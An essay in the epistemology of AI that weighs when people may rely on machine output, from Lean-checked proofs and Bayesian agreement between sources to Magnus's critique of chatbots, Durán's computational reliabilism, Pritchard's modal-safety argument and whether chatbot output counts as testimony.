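Mathematical proof is the best example. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them come with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which every step is explicit enough for a computer to check. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program independent of the model that wrote the proof, applies fixed rules and rejects any step that doesn't follow. Other manuscripts have only an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports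 OpenAI's warning that these unformalised results could contain errors.

Two equally impressive manuscripts by the same model can therefore deserve very different degrees of belief if only one is formalised. To believe an unformalised proof, a reader has to work through it, find an expert who has, or rely on the model's record with similar proofs. A reader of a Lean proof doesn't need to do any of these. The number of failed attempts doesn't matter either, because the kernel would reject a million bad proofs and accept only the good one. But after many attempts at a prose proof, the ones that survive checking may be those whose mistakes are hardest to spot.

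Readers of a Lean proof still have to read the formal theorem and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof, to check that they match the claim in the manuscript. Lean would accept a proof that every number that is both even and odd is the sum of two primes, since there are no such numbers. Someone who mistook this for Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, would be misled by a valid proof. Readers also have to trust Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, but many mathematicians with no stake in this model use the same kernel.

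Fricker argues that hearers need an effective filter to meet her strict standard of reliability. The filter must stop them from believing any false statement they might easily encounter, and it can be a conscious judgement or an automatic reaction. A proof checker comes close to this ideal, but few answers outside mathematics come with anything like it. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists, but he has to read it to see whether it supports his argument. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code on a few test inputs learns only that it works on those inputs. The hospital could confirm many of the program's answers with a biopsy, but hospitals read scans partly to avoid needless biopsies.

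### Agreement between sources

When nobody can check an answer directly, a second opinion may help. The value of a report depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

Suppose a source reports a claim as true with probability 0.6 when it is true and 0.4 when it is false, which is slightly better than a coin toss. If the claim has a 50% chance of being true, the odds are 1 to 1. One report of "true" multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which raises the probability to 60%. Three independent reports multiply them by 1.5³ = 3.375, which raises it to 77%, and ten raise it to 98%. Several poor sources can therefore be reliable together, but the result also depends on the claim's initial probability. If that were only 1%, three such reports would raise it to just over 3%.

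The calculation depends heavily on the sources being independent. If the second and third sources merely repeat the first, their agreement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 60%. If a second source copies the first source half the time and otherwise judges for itself, its agreement raises the probability from 60% to 63%, compared with 69% for a fully independent source.

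Independent sources may still agree nearly all the time, as two good thermometers do because they respond to the same temperature. Agreement loses its value as evidence when it has a cause other than the truth, as when ten newspapers print one agency's report. Agreement among language models may have such a cause, because developers train them on much of the same text. A website that seems to confirm a chatbot's answer may also have been written by a chatbot.

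Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than consulting one once. This may be slightly too pessimistic, since a chatbot that has made up a reference may make up a different one on the next attempt, and the mismatch would expose the fabrication. But agreement between systems is weaker evidence when their errors are more correlated.

The same formula shows that a source can be useful even if it is usually wrong. If a source says "true" with probability 0.4 when a claim is true and 0.6 when it is false, hearing it say "true" lowers the claim's probability from 50% to 40%. Before her surgery, Bertha was a perfect source of this kind, because a listener with her list could have worked out from each mistake which animal she was looking at.

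### Sources with a known bias

Most biased sources are less regular than Bertha, but the blogger Scott Alexander is fairly optimistic about them in *Bounded Distrust* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). He thinks that they keep to unwritten rules about which falsehoods they will risk, so people who know the rules can still learn from them. Although he is a liberal who doesn't trust Fox News, he would believe live footage on the channel of a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium. Fox may slant its coverage, but inventing a shooting would go far beyond anything it has done before and could cause a giant scandal.

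Knowing which rules a source follows takes some skill. Alexander discusses a *Washington Post* article that made Abraham Lincoln look like a friend and admirer of Karl Marx, mostly through literally true statements. For example, it mentioned that Marx had sent Lincoln letters but not that presidents receive thousands of them. He thinks a conservative could see through the article and still believe the same newspaper when it reported that nobody had rigged the 2020 election, because every major institution had scrutinised that claim. In Astral Codex Ten's *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media*, he argues that news organisations often mislead people by choosing which facts to report but very rarely make facts up.

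Dan Davies proposed a much harsher rule in a 2004 blog post about the Iraq war. Drawing on case studies from business school, he wrote that fibbers' forecasts are worthless. People who want a project to go ahead tend to make inaccurate projections, and he thinks it is futile to correct for this by shading their figures down. He thinks that if you doubt a forecaster's integrity, you shouldn't use the forecast even as a starting point. He also stressed the importance of audits, in which a company compares the results of finished projects with the original projections.

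Alexander and Davies mostly discuss different kinds of statement. A report of a shooting at a stadium is far more likely if there has been one, because a false report would soon be exposed and badly hurt the channel. But suppose a manager's company approves any project with a forecast return of at least 10%, and he forecasts 12% for every project he likes, whether the true figure is 15%, 5% or a loss. His forecast leaves the odds unchanged, so lowering it to 8% would be no better than making up a number. If he always doubled the true figure instead, his company could recover it by halving his forecasts.

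Davies's rule is still too strict if it covers everything a fibber predicts. If the same manager forecasts that his favourite project will lose money, his company should listen, because he had a strong incentive to forecast the opposite.

A different weakness of Alexander's approach is that the rules can change. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying in *On Bounded Distrust* (2022), would also believe the report from Yankee Stadium, because it makes a specific physical claim that people could quickly disprove, and a channel that opposes gun control has no motive to invent a shooting. If there were no footage and the report came from a channel that welcomed such stories, his confidence would drop from near certainty to about 95%. But he thinks sources now face much milder consequences for breaking the old rules, and that Alexander describes the media of 1995 better than those of 2022. He adds that a source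 may break even a strict rule once, when the stakes are high enough to justify losing its credibility. A long honest record offers little protection against this, because it makes people more likely to believe the lie.

People have even less experience with the kinds of falsehoods chatbots produce. Fricker notes that people in experiments are generally poor at telling from a speaker's behaviour whether he is lying. But she sees no strong evidence against the view that in everyday life they use their background knowledge of society to screen out dishonest and incompetent speakers. Much of that knowledge doesn't carry over to machines. ChatGPT invented several legal cases, which a lawyer who wants to mislead a judge will rarely do, because anyone can look a case up and he has a career to lose.

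### Magnus's objections to trusting chatbots

Magnus examines five ways people decide whether to believe what they read online and argues that all of them work badly for chatbots. He submitted the paper in November 2023 and revised it in May 2024. His main example comes from the 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, so some of his premises hold up better today than others.

People often believe a claim because it comes from an authority. Magnus denies that a chatbot could be an authority, because its output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense: produced without any concern for truth. A chatbot has a model of how people talk, he argues, but no model of the world they talk about. If developers trained one on everything people have written about chess, it might play decently for a while and then make an illegal move, or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of a move.

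The argument against trusting a chatbot has to rest on the claim that its output doesn't depend on the facts in a suitable way. Lack of concern for truth can't disqualify it, because the shop's website that Magnus is happy to believe has no such concern either, and Bertha says the opposite of what she thinks. Magnus can reasonably believe the website because its output depends on the shop's stock records.

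Magnus considers a possible counterexample to this claim. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on records of the board game Othello and found evidence that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text also includes debates about the game's history and essays on Shakespeare's play, any of which might influence its next move. This is a good reason to expect some errors, but we need a track record to know how many. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the leading models did better than generalist doctors, whom most people would accept as authorities.

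Search tools have also weakened Magnus's premise. In 2023 ChatGPT could not look up the lawyer's cases. Many chatbots can now run a search and use the results in their answers, so their output can depend on a database much as the shop's website does. Chatbots may still misread what they find or cite a real source for a claim it doesn't support, but the user can open the source and check.

Magnus's argument about style still largely holds. People who can write like a physicist usually know some physics, because they tend to learn both together, but a language model can learn the style whether or not it gets the physics right. Newer models are right more often, but their wrong answers are as well written as their right ones, so readers still can't tell them apart by the prose.

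Readers can also ask whether a claim is plausible. ChatGPT told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a little-known idea in the philosophy of science, was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows nothing about the thesis can see that the names don't match. Magnus concludes that plausibility can discredit a chatbot's answer but can't support one, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish guesses from assertions. But developers can now train a model to express doubt, and testers can measure whether its doubtful answers are wrong more often. Checking for absurd answers has probably become less useful, since newer models make fewer mistakes that any reader could spot.

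Magnus's most interesting argument is about calibration, which is asking a source about things we already know and, if it does well, trusting it on the rest. This works with ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where ours does. But ChatGPT gave fairly good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, and often terrible ones about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention by name. When Magnus asked about the thesis first, the chatbot replied that it had no information. It gave false accounts only after he had asked about inductive risk, so the questions he might have used to test it helped to cause the error.

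A chatbot with a search tool might well find the right papers, so this example may no longer work, but calibration is still weak evidence. Magnus notes that it is an argument from a track record, and that the record is usually very short. Ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, by the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates. The answers checked are also about subjects the user already knows, not the ones the user needs help with.

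The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources should also use a chatbot. A reasonable answer is that search tools can help people find the right page, which is often harder than reading it. But Magnus predicts that people will often go no further than the chatbot, just as most of us stopped checking the internet against older media. Better tools don't remove this worry and may give people even less reason to look further.

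Magnus allows that there may be methods besides these five, and asks only that nobody trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. A published test can supply such a reason if independent testers asked a named version several hundred questions of the relevant kind and checked the answers. The result goes out of date when the developers change the system, as Magnus points out, but the testers can repeat the test on the new version. Someone who relies on the result, like Fred, has to take another person's word that the source is good, so he should find out who the testers were and whether they had anything to gain from a high score.

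## Opaque systems and whether reliability is enough

A published test can give people a reason to rely on a system that nobody understands. Many critics think people should also be able to see how the system reaches its answers. If the hospital's doctors could follow the screening program's steps from scan to diagnosis, they could check those steps for mistakes.

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know everything relevant to whether its result is right. Sometimes she can learn what she is missing, as when a doctor asks an engineer how a scanner works. But Koskinen (2023) explains in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that Humphreys considered some computations essentially opaque, meaning that people, given the kind of beings they are, could never know everything relevant. If a scan takes a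 billion multiplications, a person checking one per second would need about 32 years to check them all.

Some researchers write programs that explain other programs. One such program, LIME, fits a simple model to a complicated model's predictions for cases similar to the one being explained. If the complicated model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as reasons for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it. But the simple model is a different model, and Koskinen points out that nobody can guarantee that it reflects how the original reached its conclusion.

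Even an accurate explanation can raise a false alarm. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a tiny program that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. When x and y are both 1, z is 1.3, and an explanation could reasonably list y as a contributor. But z is always 0 when x is 0 and at least 1 when x is 1, so the program never makes a mistake. An irrelevant feature in an explanation is therefore a reason to investigate a program but doesn't prove that its answers are wrong.

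### Computational reliabilism

By 2004 Humphreys had concluded that computational science must stop insisting on transparency. The best-known alternative is computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán first developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) extends it to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it, and a system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time.

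So far this is process reliabilism applied to computers. Durán adds that reliability is a propensity. It concerns what a system would do over an appropriate range of cases, so a good record doesn't guarantee it. Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so people have to look for what he calls reliability indicators. These are methods, measurements, skills and practices that support a system's reliability and that people can examine without following its inner workings. He compares them to our reasons for trusting a microscope, which include the optical laws behind its design, its user's training and a scientific community that can judge her reports.

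Durán sorts the indicators into three types. The first, technical performance, includes test accuracy, how the developers collected their data, whether they tried the system on unfamiliar inputs and how it handles errors. It also includes past failures. For example, the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses of radiation after inadequate testing. It had cryptic error messages and no backup safety mechanism, so those features in a similar machine are reason for concern.

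The second type, computer-based scientific practice, covers the system's connection with established knowledge. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, used a map of known relations between genes, diseases and drugs to pick out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a version that finds a drug by data analysis alone, and says that researchers shouldn't believe its answer until they have compared it with what they know about the disease and run clinical trials. This type also includes expert knowledge, because someone has to decide what a word such as "healthy" means in the program.

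The third type, which he calls the social construction of reliability, is the debate, replication and criticism that follow an output. For example, other scientists warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the team that had proposed it accepted limits on its use. Durán also discusses a neural network, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The statistics were correct, presumably because hospitals gave these patients extra care. A hospital that sent them home because of the rating would have removed the care that kept their risk low. Doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma could spot this problem, but a more accurate network would have reproduced it.

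Durán gives no formula for combining the indicators. Each one supports reliability to some degree, and its weight depends on the system and its use. He thinks good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, even when combined with good scientific practice. He admits that he hasn't worked out how to rank the indicators or what to do when they conflict. This makes his theory more useful as a checklist than as a way to measure reliability.

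### More than test accuracy

Durán's main example of why accuracy isn't enough is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure called AUC, which means that it would give a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal about 95% of the time. Durán reads the score more loosely, as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

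Durán holds that no one could be justified in believing that a person is a criminal on the basis of this network's output. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only facial features.

His verdict is right, but an ordinary reliabilist could also reach it by asking about the range of cases. About two in five of the people in the photographs were criminals. Suppose the network correctly classified 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police used it in a town where one person in 100 is a criminal. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 16% of those flagged would be criminals. It might do even worse on photographs from other sources. The lack of any scientific connection between faces and crime is a reason to expect such failures before anyone has tested for them.

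This suggests that indicators are better understood as evidence of reliability than as part of what makes a system reliable. Durán leaves the question open, but it matters for the clock that the apprentice made by guesswork. If the indicators are evidence, a year of accurate readings can make up for how the clock was made. If a system needs indicators of every type to be reliable, the clock is unreliable however well it keeps time, which is hard to believe.

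Suppose the hospital is choosing between two screening programs that each got 950 of its 1,000 scans right. The developers of the first used scans from a dozen hospitals, asked radiologists to define "disease" and let two other hospitals repeat the test. The developers of the second used scans from a single machine, the same model as the hospital's own. The hospital still has good reason to prefer the first program, especially if it plans to buy a new scanner. Once it has tested both programs on 1,000 scans from the new machine, how they were developed and tested before will matter much less for ordinary patients. It will still matter for a patient with a metal implant, because the hospital has no test results for patients like her.

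### Who can assess the evidence?

That patient can't inspect training data or judge a dispute between radiologists. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that Durán's theory pays too little attention to the people who must use it. They discuss KIARA, a project developing a rescue robot for places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot's software might label an object "door, 100%". A newcomer may think the object is certainly a door, while an experienced operator knows that the software can be wrong. The robot also maps radiation, but the map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated room.

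Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability belongs to the whole process that ends in a person's belief. For example, a doctor who believes the screening program's answers except about patients with scars, and asks her colleagues about those patients, forms beliefs more reliably than a doctor who believes every answer, although both use the same program. In reply to an earlier criticism, Durán (2025) says in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that the relevant process includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain an algorithm. Schmidt and Blatt welcome this but think he hasn't worked out what follows from it.

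They also argue that the required level of reliability rises with the moral stakes. Suppose you drive past your bank on a Friday, see a long queue and decide to come back the next day, because you remember the bank being open on Saturdays. We may say that you know it will be open if a late deposit would cost you only a small fine, but that you don't know and should check if a late deposit would be disastrous. Philosophers disagree about this example, and it is at least as natural to say that you know equally well in both cases but have more reason to check in the second. On either view, a hospital needs better evidence before letting a program decide on surgery than before letting one sort the waiting list.

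Schmidt and Blatt recommend that most people rely on certifiers, expert institutions that test systems and the training of their users against public standards. Certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a document that lists a system's main parts, important design choices, the problems its developers expect and the steps they have taken against them. Durán's theory therefore still requires some transparency, although a construction model is far easier to provide than an account of every calculation.

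Schmidt and Blatt think it is usually reasonable to take a certifier's word in liberal democracies, where critics are free to expose misconduct. But a certifier can have a track record too, and the public should ask how many of the systems it approved later failed.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh instead objects that a reliable program may be right for the wrong reasons. His main example is a type of COVID-19 detector that Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied in 2021. The X-rays of infected patients came from one collection and those of other patients from another. The detector learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the amount of space above patients' shoulders. It therefore did extremely well on test images from the same two collections, but less well on X-rays from elsewhere.

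He argues that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. On his account, a person knows something only if her belief is true and would also have been true in similar situations where she believed the same thing. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right doesn't know the time, because a minute later she would have believed the same thing and been wrong. The COVID-19 detector has a similar fault, since a healthy patient could have got a positive result by standing differently. DeGrave's team tested for this by combining images of healthy lungs with backgrounds from infected patients, and the network did worse on them.

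A reliabilist can reply that this network isn't reliable. Its good results came from a narrow set of images, and it fails when its reliability is measured over a reasonable range of hospitals. Durán's indicators would also count against it, because no medical theory connects the space above a patient's shoulders with a virus.

Another of Vandenburgh's examples is harder to answer in this way. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "no disease" is right 98% of the time, and this will hold in any hospital with similar patients. But a patient learns nothing from its answer, because it would have been the same if she had been ill. She may reasonably believe that she is healthy, but only because the disease is rare. So even a very high success rate is not enough to make a program useful, and its answers must also depend on whether the patient is ill.

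Vandenburgh doesn't require a program to work in all conceivable conditions. A detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 may be adequate where nobody has SARS. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses of COVID-19 don't give knowledge, because any of those patients could easily have had SARS and received the same answer. He treats deliberate tampering in the same way. Visitors to an ordinary zoo can know that they are looking at a zebra, even though a prankster could paint a mule to look like one. Similarly, a program that is easy to fool can give knowledge if the hospital protects its scans from tampering.

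### The parachute argument

Pritchard uses a similar condition, modal safety, to argue that nobody should simply trust generative AI. An outcome is modally safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. If someone dangles from the side of a penthouse and survives, her survival is not modally safe, because she could easily have lost her grip and died. Her survival would be modally safe if she had spent the evening indoors watching television.

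Pritchard applies this to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He grants that it is reliable in the sense that it will very probably open, but he thinks a skydiver shouldn't trust it because it could easily fail. A car that barely starts each morning is untrustworthy for the same reason, even if it has always started so far. He thinks skydivers carry a reserve parachute because two parachutes could not easily both fail.

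Beliefs can be fragile in the same way. Suppose you hold a losing lottery ticket and, before you see the result, conclude from the long odds that it has lost. You are right, and this way of forming beliefs almost never fails, but Pritchard denies that you know the ticket has lost, because your belief would have been false if a few coloured balls had fallen differently. If you read the result in a respected newspaper, you do know, because the paper takes great care to print the right numbers.

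His argument about AI can be set out as follows:

1. It is appropriate to rely on a source of information only if its answers could not easily be false.
2. A generative model's answers could easily be false, even if nearly all of them are true.
3. Therefore, it isn't appropriate to rely on a generative model.

Pritchard adds that knowledge also requires modal safety, so a person who believes an answer only because a generative model gave it doesn't know that it is true. She can still gain knowledge with the model's help if she checks the answer independently. He limits his conclusion to current generative AI and allows that developers might one day remove the problem.

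The case for the second premise rests on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as facts, sometimes with invented sources. Pritchard says they reveal what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". A model usually gives true answers because its developers trained it to imitate people who know what they are talking about. But it isn't trying to say what is true, so it can suddenly produce something wildly false. Pritchard also notes, as evidence, that a model may correctly describe only one of two pictures that people can't tell apart.

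### Fragility and probability

The parachute example is persuasive in large part because the stakes are so high. A 1% chance of failure is terrible for a parachute, because a skydiver without a reserve would have about a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 jumps. Those odds alone are enough reason for her to refuse to use it. They also explain why skydivers carry a reserve. If two parachutes each fail once in 100 jumps, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same jump only once in 10,000 jumps.

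Comparing two other parachutes helps separate fragility from probability. The first comes close to failing on every jump but fails only once in a million. The second opens easily unless someone at the factory has packed it wrongly, which happens once in 100. Any sensible skydiver would choose the first. Pritchard could reply that the second is fragile too, because a packing error could easily have happened. But if a 1% chance is enough to make failure an easy possibility, it is hard to say what modal safety adds to a low probability of failure.

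Knowing how close a system came to failing is useful when we are unsure of its probability of failure. A parachute that barely opens in dry weather may not open in damp weather, so its near-failures are evidence that its measured 99% reliability won't hold in new conditions. For the same reason, a hospital should worry if tiny changes to a scan reverse the program's answer, even if its answers on the original scans were all correct.

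The second premise is also too general. Pritchard's pictures show that some inputs can mislead a model, but Vandenburgh discusses the same kind of research and concludes that such cases don't matter unless someone is likely to tamper with the inputs. Every model did worse on Wu and colleagues' altered cases, which is better evidence that some correct answers could easily have been wrong. But this isn't true of all a model's answers. A chatbot may name the capital of France correctly however anyone asks, and still invent a reference for an obscure legal point. Modal safety varies from question to question, so people need to know whether theirs is the kind a model could easily get wrong.

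### Human experts by the same standard

The hospital's doctors make twice as many mistakes as the program. If the patient shouldn't rely on the program because its answer could easily have been false, it seems she shouldn't rely on the doctors either.

Pritchard accepts that human experts make mistakes but thinks their mistakes differ from those of a generative model. A confused expert is still trying to give accurate information and a liar is trying to give inaccurate information, while a model is doing neither. That may be a good reason not to think of a model as a person, but modal safety concerns how easily an answer could have been false. Good intentions don't settle that, since a conscientious doctor could easily miss a tumour at the end of a night shift.

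Like opaque AI systems, human experts often can't explain their answers. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) borrows an example from Richard Feldman in which a novice and an expert both identify a bird as a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert's belief is justified because she can reliably recognise birds, even though she couldn't describe the mental process she used.

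A better defence of Pritchard's distinction would rest on the pattern of errors. Suppose that a doctor reads 1,000 scans and is right about all 800 easy ones and half of the 200 difficult ones. She can tell which are difficult and says so. A program is equally reliable overall, with 900 right, but its errors are scattered over easy and difficult scans, and it never gives a warning. A patient with an easy scan can still be much more confident in the doctor, whose answer could not easily have been wrong.

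Pritchard says models fail "in surprising ways", which suggests he has a similar contrast in mind. But he gives no figures showing that experts' mistakes are more predictable, and some systems don't fit the contrast. For example, the screening program's mistakes are concentrated among patients with scars, whom doctors can often recognise. If users know where to expect a system's errors, its answers in other cases may have more modal safety than an expert's.

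### Does action require knowledge?

Even if a program can't give knowledge, the hospital may still have good reason to use it. Vandenburgh disagrees, because he thinks we have to know something before we can stop inquiring and act on it. He supports this with a well-known legal example in which an unidentified bus causes a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses. It was probably a Blue Bus, but most people think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on this evidence alone.

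Courts have special reasons for this reluctance. If market share were enough to establish liability, Blue Bus would have to pay for every unexplained bus crash in the city, including those its competitors caused, and it couldn't avoid this by hiring more careful drivers. These reasons don't apply to a city engineer deciding which company to call first, and she should start with Blue Bus.

Medicine is usually more like the engineer's problem. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis may give antibiotics before she knows whether the patient has it, because waiting for the test results could kill the patient. A patient whose scan the program has marked "disease" has an 86% chance of being ill, if she resembles the test patients. That is a good reason to have a biopsy, but not to have an organ removed without one. In both cases the decision depends on the odds, the harm each mistake would do,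 and the risk and expense of finding out more.

The lottery also shows that a belief that isn't knowledge can be more likely to be true than one that is. Suppose the chance of winning is one in ten million and a newspaper misprints the winning numbers once in 100,000 draws. Most of us would say that a reader of the newspaper knows the winning numbers, while someone who thinks only about the odds doesn't know that her ticket has lost. Yet her belief is 100 times less likely to be false than the reader's. Pritchard remarks that you would be appalled if a friend tore up your ticket because of the odds. You would be, but tearing it up gains nothing and might cost you a fortune. Going to work as usual before you hear the result also relies on the odds, and nobody would be appalled by that.

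Knowledge seems to matter more for what people tell one another. A doctor who says "you have cancer" implies that she knows it, so if she has only the program's answer, she should say that the scan suggests cancer and that the patient needs a further test. Pritchard's argument is a good reason to be careful about such statements, but it doesn't show that the hospital should reject a program that is more likely to be right than its doctors.

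### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys raised a related objection to reliabilism in 2020. He argued that a single error can be so bad that we should stop regarding an algorithm as a source of knowledge, even if the error hardly changes its success rate. Durán illustrates this with Ariane 5, a rocket that destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. The software failed when it had to store a number above 32,767, the largest its format could hold, because Ariane 5 moved faster horizontally than Ariane 4.

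Durán replies with rules for deciding when to keep, suspend or revise our confidence after such an error. If conditions have changed, we should suspend confidence only for the new conditions. For example, when people started wearing masks, users of a face-recognition system should have stopped relying on it for masked faces until someone had developed and tested a method that worked on them. If the indicator we relied on turns out to be wrong, as with facial features and crime, we must replace it. If nobody thought of the relevant indicator, wider scrutiny by experts and the public may reveal it. He also thinks we can dismiss a random error as bad luck, and suggests running the algorithm again to see whether the error recurs.

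The rule about changed conditions is the most useful. It allows the hospital to stop using the program for patients with scars while keeping it for everyone else, and it partly answers Pritchard, because it confines trust to conditions in which errors are less likely. The test for bad luck works poorly for chatbots. A chatbot that invents a different reference each time never repeats the same error, but its tendency to invent references isn't bad luck, so testers should check whether it makes any error of that kind again. The test was also impractical for Ariane 5, because the engineers couldn't simply have repeated the launch. Durán accepts this and treats the crash as a case of relying on the wrong indicator.

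He also objects that Humphreys seems to ask for more than any theory of justification can provide, since all algorithms make errors and some will be serious. This seems right. One false identification in 10,000 barely changes the chance that the next one will be correct. The harm it does may be a good reason to restrict how the police use the system, but the error counts heavily against the system's reliability only if it exposes a cause, such as masks, that will produce more errors.

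### Decisions that people can challenge

NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman called Kathryn as someone who shopped around for prescriptions. The records under her name included drugs for her pets. Even if NarxCare had been right about almost everyone else, she would still have needed someone to listen to her explanation and correct the record.

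Smart and colleagues argue that reliabilism is incomplete. They accept that a reliable black box can justify a belief, but deny that its reliability can justify a decision that seriously affects someone's life. Their main example is COMPAS, which predicts whether prisoners will commit further crimes and influences decisions about their release. A prisoner can't argue with the score or add circumstances that the algorithm left out. Smart and colleagues conclude that such decisions must be open to challenge and that someone must be accountable for them. They therefore argue that institutions should surround the algorithm with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper".

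Reliabilists can accept all of this, since their theory is about when beliefs are justified, not when the state may keep someone in prison. A parole board could meet the objection without anyone understanding the algorithm's calculations. It could show the prisoner the information that went into his score, tell him how well the algorithm has worked for people like him, and hear his reasons for thinking it wrong. Such hearings would also make the board's decisions more accurate if they corrected more errors than they introduced.

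Koskinen doubts that anyone can be fully accountable for an opaque system. Scientists constantly depend on work they can't check, and many philosophers think this is acceptable only because scientists can trust the colleagues who did it. When a biologist uses a microscope she doesn't understand, she trusts the engineers who do. If a system is essentially opaque, nobody understands it well enough to take full responsibility for how it works. Koskinen agrees that computational reliabilism describes how scientists use such systems, but she thinks it leaves them relying on a system without anyone to trust.

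People can take responsibility for a product without fully understanding how it works. Nobody knows exactly how lithium steadies mood, but the companies that sell it are responsible for testing it and warning of its side effects, and the doctors who prescribe it are responsible for monitoring their patients. A hospital can be responsible for its screening program in the same way.

Koskinen's objection is stronger when it concerns value judgements. A screening program must balance missed tumours against false alarms, and the hospital can choose that balance openly and defend it to patients. In a large language model, training may produce similar trade-offs that nobody chose. The developers can still be held responsible for releasing the model, but they may be unable to explain why it strikes a particular balance.

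## Whether machine output counts as testimony

Scientists who don't understand how a microscope works can trust the engineers who do. If nobody understands how a language model works, its users might still be able to trust its answers the way they trust what other people tell them, or they might have to treat the answers as instrument readings. The difference seems to matter because many philosophers think we may believe other people without first checking how reliable they are, and it is less clear that we may believe machines that way.

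### Positive reasons and default belief

The reductionist demand for positive reasons goes back to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that we believe witnesses because experience has shown us that their reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid, a critic of Hume, pointed out that children believe what adults tell them long before they can check it. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe one another. Modern anti-reductionists agree with him that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, unless she has a defeater.

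A reductionist treats a chatbot like any other unfamiliar source. Someone who asks it about a drug's side effects needs evidence that it is usually right about such questions. That evidence might come from checking some of its earlier answers or reading test results. A strict reductionist will add that published test results are also testimony and need their own support.

Reid's anti-reductionist argument for believing testimony by default relies on a natural human tendency to tell the truth, so it gives no support to text that no human wrote. Even if the default does extend to chatbots, many users have a defeater, but it has to concern the kind of question they are asking. Knowing that chatbots sometimes make things up can't be enough, since people sometimes lie and anti-reductionists don't conclude that we should doubt every passer-by. Someone who has read about the lawyers fined for citing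 invented cases has a good reason to doubt a chatbot's legal references, but hardly any reason to doubt what it says about the capital of France. In practice, then, reductionists and anti-reductionists expect much the same of an informed user. They disagree mainly about a user who knows nothing about chatbots, whom only anti-reductionists could regard as justified in believing one.

The philosopher Adam Carter defended the anti-reductionist view of ChatGPT in a 2023 talk, on the grounds that users can filter out its false answers. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, works out how much a filter could achieve. Suppose that a share *a* of a chatbot's answers are true, and that the user judges a true answer to be true, or a false one to be false, with probability *b*. She believes only the answers that pass. The chance that an answer she believes is true is then

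P(true | believed) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a chatbot is right 60% of the time and the user's judgement is right 90% of the time, then out of 100 answers she will believe 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so 93% of her beliefs will be true. A discerning user can therefore form good beliefs from a mediocre source. But Iizuka warns that nobody knows whether people can filter machine output this well, and the formula holds only if they spot false answers as easily as true ones. If the false answers are so well written that the user accepts 60% of them, she will believe 24 false answers along with the 54 true ones. Only 69% of her beliefs will be true, which is not much better than the 60% she would get by believing everything.

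### The output as an instrument reading

*Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* (Goldberg, 2012) defends treating people and mere mechanisms differently. Goldberg's reason comes from his earlier book, *Relying on Others*. Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* summarises the book's central claim, that the reliability of a hearer's belief depends partly on the thinking that produced the speaker's statement. If a doctor reasons carelessly, her patient's belief is less well justified, even though the patient did nothing wrong. Goldberg doesn't extend this to instruments such as clocks. A person who relies on an instrument is only as well justified as her own grounds for relying on it, such as its past accuracy or her reasons for trusting the manufacturer.

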